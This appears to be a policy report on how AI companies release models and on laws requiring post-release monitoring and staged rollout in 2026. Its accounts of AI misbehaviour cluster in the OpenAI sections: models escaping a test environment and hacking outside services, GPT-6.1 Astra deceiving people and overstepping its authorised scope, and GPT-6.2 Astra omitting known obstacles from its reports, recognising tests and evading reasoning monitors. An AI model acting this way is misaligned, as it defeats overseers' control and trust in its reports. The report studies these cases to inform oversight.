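By 2026 Google was releasing its smaller models even faster. It launched four versions of Gemini Flash in 106 days, about one every five weeks (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). The last, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out in September, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The three weeks between releases limit what Google can learn from the use of each version before the next one comes out. Google may have tested each version for longer than that, because several teams can work on Flash models in parallel. It also says that AI agents that repeatedly evaluate and refine its models have sped up the work.

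By contrast, Google delayed its larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised the model for June, but it still hadn't appeared in early September. Google had reportedly discarded candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash. It continued to hold the model back even after Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, publicly mocked the company ("gemini who?").

Competition can also delay a release, because a disappointing flagship model would embarrass the company. But this pressure is to improve what customers can see for themselves. It gave Google much more reason to wait for a more capable model than to spend a month looking for a rare harm.

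### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The best counterevidence comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then stopped some of its training for two weeks, its first pause in development over safety. It held back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. One of these runs restarted on August 28, after OpenAI isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

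OpenAI said the new precautions would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. Its monitoring tools now have to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff have to stop the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The pause applied to training, while work on customer products continued. OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

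OpenAI planned only a short delay before Astra's wider release. It gave selected organisations access on September 3 and promised the model to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. If so, OpenAI hadn't lost the lead by waiting, and we can't tell from this episode what it would do if a pause meant falling behind for a year.

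OpenAI also had its own reasons to slow down. Its framework committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. In the payoff table, losing researchers lowers the payoff from hurrying, and it may matter more to an AI company than losing customers.

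On August 14, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the two positions reversed the companies' usual roles, since Anthropic had been the more cautious in public.

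Both companies could have been right about their own models. Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems without permission during tests, but only because somebody had connected them to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had escaped. But each company was judging its own safeguards while it prepared to sell shares to the public, and outsiders had no common standard for comparing those safeguards. OpenAI was also rewriting its own standard, the Preparedness Framework.

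### The cancelled model and its successor

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (cited in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

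OpenAI gave up a model that it had expected to be a major improvement, especially at tasks without human help, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company found the faults in internal testing, before any customer had the model, whereas even the best staged rollout would have exposed some customers to them.

The cancellation also shows that progress on safety can be lost between versions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the next Astra model failed in this respect.

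Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision to halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. He said OpenAI hadn't published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause.

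His warning became relevant on November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the cancellation. That was 17 to 47 days later than an October release would have been. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which shows that another model in the cancelled series had come out in the meantime.

GPT-6.2 Astra's safety results were mixed. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's published findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI seems to count such omissions as deception, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The problem is related to one of the two faults that had stopped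 GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may be much milder.

The model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both make good results harder to trust. Mowshowitz already thought GPT-6 Astra behaved badly. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the dangers to grow as models improve. OpenAI still deserves credit for choosing to publish these results.

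OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra available in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its API on the day of the release, Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Customers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use it in ChatGPT Work and Codex. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, and the new model also met the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI presumably had more confidence in its safeguards by November, but there was less of a staged release before paying customers got the new model.

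The cancellation is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release even when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a long delay, because the company lost at most seven weeks. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, and other companies may have dropped or delayed models without the public finding out.

### Ways to wait together

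OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development. Companies could coordinate in three ways, but none yet obliges anyone to delay a release.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires about release timing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared limits on capability | Proposed by OpenAI's leaders | Nothing yet; companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit |
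| White House accord | Signed by six companies on September 29 | No minimum test period, stages or waiting |
| Outside auditors under the accord | Companies are to hire them by December 31 | No duty to wait for the auditor's findings |

Shared limits would come closest to changing companies' incentives. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. If every company complied, none could win customers by rushing out an untested model that exceeded the limit.

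The companies would first have to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A capability limit also wouldn't slow the release of models below it. A company could still give one to a billion people overnight, so the limits would need to come with rules on staged release. Competition law may be another obstacle, since regulators tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to delay their products.

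The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have already signed the White House accord, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees it all.

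The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but said it was only "a start". A company could follow all four layers and still test a model for three days, because the duty to fix problems has no deadline and the company doesn't have to hold back the model in the meantime. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on minimum test periods.

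Outside auditors, who would assess whether a company's controls work, may turn out to be the most useful part of the agreement. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire them by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Barez worries that companies could capture such arrangements for their own benefit, and an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract will find it hard to call a release premature.

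Auditors could help even without the power to stop a release, if companies let them publish basic facts about each model, such as how many days testing lasted, how long each release stage ran and whether any serious finding was unresolved on release day. If companies hurry mainly because they suspect their rivals of hurrying, this evidence might slow them down. But if each company would gain by releasing first even when it knew its rivals were waiting, publication would help only if customers, insurers or investors punished companies that cut their tests.

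## Legal duties to monitor AI after release and to release it in stages

A law binds every competitor, so it can remove the advantage of hurrying. Under a monitoring duty, a company has to watch for harm after release and report it to officials. Under a staging duty, it can give a model to only a limited number of people until somebody has examined the results. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require monitoring or reporting for powerful AI models, but none of them requires companies to release models in stages.

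### Europe's monitoring rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" AI systems. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI safety components in machines. *Article 72* of the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

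Makers must also report serious incidents to national authorities under the European Commission's *Article 73*. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the same definition.

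Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products, according to the trade body Leaseurope. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering parts of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in the ninth chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so the delay seems to postpone them in practice too.

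Article 55, which has applied since August 2, 2025, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has this risk, and the Commission can add other models, for instance because they have many users. *Article 55* requires makers of these models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

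A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to post-market monitoring, the organised collection and review of field data after release. It suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and studies with outside researchers, but doesn't require any particular one.

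Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. Those six weeks are two thirds of the time that GPT-5.6 Luna was the default for free ChatGPT users.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold. Heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full text of the Californian law, under which developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

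- Somebody gains access to the model's file without permission, changes it or steals it, and a death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a death or injury results.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

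All three states define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

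A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to incidents, but none of the three laws prescribes how it should look for them.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. The table adds the European rules.

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine |
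|---|---|---|---|
| EU Articles 72 and 73, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Article 55 with the code, general-purpose models | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 15 days for serious harm to health; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
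| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million |

(For large companies, the European maximum is whichever figure is higher. The Next Web reported the fines for general-purpose models in August 2026.)

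The American fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large, while the European maximum for the same company would be at least 3%.

The short deadlines matter less than when the clock starts. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that spends six months deciding whether its model was responsible could still report on time. Consumer-product law has a similar weakness, as the Rock 'n Play case showed. Illinois leaves less room for delay because the General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts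 the 72 hours once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states does. The auditor will check whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a good result won't necessarily mean that its models are safe. If a developer releases a new model every nine weeks, it will release about six between audits.

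The public will learn little from the incident reports because California exempts them from its public records law. The state's emergency office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

### Slow and diffuse harms under the monitoring laws

The state laws would fail to cover almost any slow or diffuse harm, because they define a catastrophe as a single incident. If a chatbot's advice about medicines led to 60 deaths in different towns over a year, these would probably count as 60 incidents. Even if they counted as one, bad medical advice isn't among the kinds of conduct the definition covers. The GM ignition switch, which Feinberg linked to 124 deaths, killed people in separate crashes. A developer wouldn't have to report a similar fault in an AI model in any of these states unless it had lost control of the model.

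The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems set no minimum number of victims and cover indirect harm, but an ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 limits reporting to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves other incidents to the rules for those devices. Article 72 concerns monitoring of the software's performance, so a maker could monitor its software perfectly without noticing if doctors who use AI in colonoscopies find fewer growths on the days they work without it.

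Article 55 and the code are the most likely to cover a slow harm. The code lists public mental health among the risks that signatories should consider, and serious harm to a person's mental health is reportable. If a company suspected that its flattering model had worsened somebody's delusions, it would have 15 days to report the case. The code's examples also include sexual images made without consent, so it could cover a case like Grok's, which the American definitions would not cover.

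Even so, a company could follow the code and still miss a harm that can't be detected in any single case. If a chatbot worsened depression as slightly as Facebook did among students, its maker would never become aware that the model was involved in any one case, so the 15-day period would never begin.

Signatories must assess risks to society as well as report incidents, but they have considerable discretion over which risks to pursue. Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Loneliness isn't one of these four. A long-term panel of users would count as monitoring, but the code doesn't require one.

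The code also defines post-market monitoring as lasting only until the maker stops offering the model. If a model were offered for nine months, a harm that takes a year to appear would come after monitoring had ended. The maker might still find the harm while monitoring a later model, but only if it asked people which models they had used before.

### Stages for drugs and driverless cars

Drug regulation is the best-known system of compulsory stages. In the United States, a company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people, and then approval to sell it.

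| Stage | Typical number of people | Typical length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safety and dose |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | First evidence that the drug works, and side effects |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Benefit and side effects in a larger group |
| After approval | Everyone who is prescribed it | As long as it is on sale | Rare and slow harms |

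The FDA estimates in its guide to drug development that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of clinical trials, a third pass the second, and 25 to 30% pass the third. When a drug fails a phase, the company normally stops developing it, having exposed hundreds of people to it instead of millions.

A drug side effect that doesn't appear among 3,000 people could still affect one in 1,000, by the rule of three, so monitoring has to continue after approval. A 2007 law lets the FDA order further studies of an approved drug if it suspects a serious risk. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs the agency approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

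The painkiller Vioxx shows that a long study with a comparison group can reveal more than use by millions of ordinary people. The FDA approved it in 1999. In a trial published the following year, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on another painkiller, naproxen, but Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen might have protected people. A later trial tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel by comparing it with a placebo in 2,586 people. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo. Heart attacks are so common that no doctor could have recognised the pattern from individual patients. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

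California's system for driverless cars is closer to a software release. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for tests with a safety driver, another for tests without one, and a third for public use. It can limit the roads, speeds and weather in which a company operates. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

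In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled 950 cars, far fewer than in an ordinary car recall.

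The stages had kept the fleet small, and the permits allowed officials to act without first proving a defect in court, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission may have to do. But a permit system depends on honest evidence as much as a recall system does. The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits and said that Cruise had not at first shown it the video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators.

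### What AI laws require before release

None of the AI laws described above requires a developer to release a general-purpose model to a small group before releasing it to everyone. In California, a developer must publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its release, so the developer can publish the report and release the model to everyone at the same time. New York requires identical reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois uses the same wording about timing.

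California's duty also applies to each new or substantially modified model, however many users it has. If a company first releases a model to 20 partners and later to the public without changing it, the law doesn't seem to require a second report.

The European code is stricter. Signatories can release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they have to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies themselves decide how much risk is acceptable, though they have to do so in advance.

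The code lists staged access, including gradual expansion based on post-market monitoring, as one of several possible safeguards. A company might have to release a model in stages if it couldn't make the risk acceptable in another way. If its tests indicate that the risk is acceptable, it can release the model overnight.

California law could still make a voluntary promise binding, because the state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that wrote "at least two weeks at 1% of users" into its framework would have to keep to it. The risk of a fine gives companies an incentive to promise little. A company could also remove the promise later, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the retreat would at least be public. The White House accord doesn't require staged release either.

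### The June 2026 order and Anthropic's withdrawn models

The US government has intervened in releases without a law requiring staged release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up what Latham & Watkins call a voluntary review process for new frontier models. The framework would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

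On June 12, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1.

Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, and they can also apply to foreigners inside the United States. The government can require a licence for a particular product without passing a new law. A company whose product is open to anyone over the internet may have to withdraw it from everyone if it can't reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

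Critics see the voluntary review and the power to withdraw models as together creating a licensing system. The order doesn't require a company to get permission before selling a model, as a licence would, but a company that has watched its rival lose two models for 19 days has a strong reason to ask. Later the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request.

Under an ordinary licensing system, companies would also know what they had to show, how long a decision would take and how to appeal. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike, or whether a company on bad terms with the government has to wait longer.

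Thirty days of government access is no substitute for a staged rollout. Officials can test for dangerous abilities, including some that only they have the classified knowledge to recognise. But they don't use the model as the public would, so their review produces no data on how it performs in public use. Thirty days is also the maximum, so the government may get less time.

The withdrawal showed that a government can have a leading model taken out of service quickly. That power could greatly shorten the correction lag for a serious fault that appeared after release, provided that officials had good evidence and used clear rules.

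### China's checks before public release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before releasing an AI service to the public if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers general-purpose chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

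Many of the questions concern political content, though the standard also covers discrimination, privacy and other harms. A test of this size helps find common faults but can miss rare ones, because a model could give 1,000 acceptable answers and still have a failure rate of one in 333.

China requires companies to register an AI service before release, but once registered, the service can be opened to everyone, with no compulsory stages. After release, companies must handle complaints, and stop and report illegal content. This combination of duties is broadly similar to Europe's, except that officials check the service before release instead of leaving that judgement to the company.

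### Proposals for compulsory stages

Several proposals go further. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues discussed licensing the release of the most capable models and monitoring them afterwards. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, took the FDA as its model and argued that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe. An American Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would forbid developers to release an advanced AI system unless they had taken part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

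These proposals would mainly require AI to pass a check before release. Guerreiro and colleagues' model comes closer to compulsory staged release, since it starts with a limit on the number of users.

Somebody would also have to judge the results of each stage. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed an independent review board. Researchers would apply for access to a model, the board would weigh the benefits and risks and advise the developer, and the developer would make the final decision. This board would have no legal power and would deal with research access, but a law could give a similar board control over each expansion of a public release.

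Such a law would have to set the size and minimum length of each stage, the harms to be counted and the results that would stop the rollout. Suppose it requires two weeks at 1% of a billion users, then two weeks at 10%, and forbids further expansion while a serious warning is unresolved. The earlier fault, which harms one user in 10 million each day, would cause about 14 cases in the first stage. The second stage would bring the total to 20 in less than a day, and 300 more people would be harmed during the 30-day correction. That makes 320 cases, compared with 3,020 in an overnight release. Most of this reduction depends on the ban on expansion during an unresolved warning. Without it, the company could expand on schedule after the fourth week, and everyone would be exposed for most of the 30-day correction.

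### Delay, favoured insiders and official capacity

The obvious objection to those two stages is delay, since they would take up 28 of the 63 days between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 on the free plan. Most new models don't have a serious hidden fault, so people would usually wait four weeks for nothing. A regulator blamed for accidents but not for late benefits may also keep lengthening the stages. FDA reviews commonly take ten months after the agency accepts an application, which would be far too long for a small chatbot update.

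The delay from staged release does less harm than it seems, because people can keep using the old model in the meantime, and a company can lose customers to a faster rival only if the law doesn't cover that rival. But a workable law would need a faster release process for models that fix a known danger.

Compulsory stages could also favour insiders, as limited releases already do when a company chooses the early users. Established AI companies can afford the lawyers and paperwork more easily than newcomers. Choosing early users at random avoids much of the favouritism in selection when the purpose is to find ordinary faults. It doesn't work when those users need particular skills, as in Project Glasswing, so a board should publish its criteria and the names of the organisations it admits. The secrecy around the American framework strengthens the objection that compulsory stages favour insiders.

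Regulators' limited capacity may be a greater difficulty than either. One employee at NHTSA gave each complaint well under a minute, and a board that read rollout data this quickly would only make releases look safer than they were. The people who led the drafting of the European code warned of the same problem in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted higher pay and faster recruitment, because bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute compete for the few leading experts interested in government work.

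Only 5 to 15 companies were expected to fall under the strictest rules, so overseeing them isn't an impossibly large job. Fees from companies could pay for the oversight, as they pay for most of the FDA's drug review programme. The fees would give a board enough money to hire good people, but might also make it reluctant to upset the companies that fund it. A sensible compromise would be to apply automatic limits to ordinary releases and have officials examine only those that produced a warning.

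### Evasion by small updates

If the law required staged release only for major releases, a company could avoid the requirement by splitting a major release into a series of minor updates. A model can change without getting a new name, as when OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant three weeks after its launch. If each update were allowed to raise the rate of a fault by up to 5%, 12 updates could raise it by about 80% (1.05¹² ≈ 1.8) without any of them exceeding the limit.

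California's reporting duty covers "substantially modified" models, but it leaves a gap because each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. The European code allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which must normally have gone through a full assessment. That requirement is a useful protection, but each newly assessed model can become a reference in turn, so small changes might still add up.

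One remedy is to compare every update with the last version that completed all the stages, instead of with the version just before it. In the example, the company would then exceed the 5% limit at the second update. This might also have helped with GPT-4o, whose flattery had built up over more than one version.

The FDA lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what results they will accept. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying for approval each time. A chatbot company could likewise get advance permission to improve speed or correct factual errors, while a change to how the model responds to distressed users would still have to be released in stages.

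The company would still decide which category a change belonged to, and it could make an honest mistake, as OpenAI did with the changes behind the update that made its model flatter users. A safer rule would put every change that reaches many people through at least a short first stage, long enough to catch sudden faults, and reserve longer stages for bigger changes. Rollbacks should be exempt if the earlier version has already been through the stages and doesn't have the same fault.
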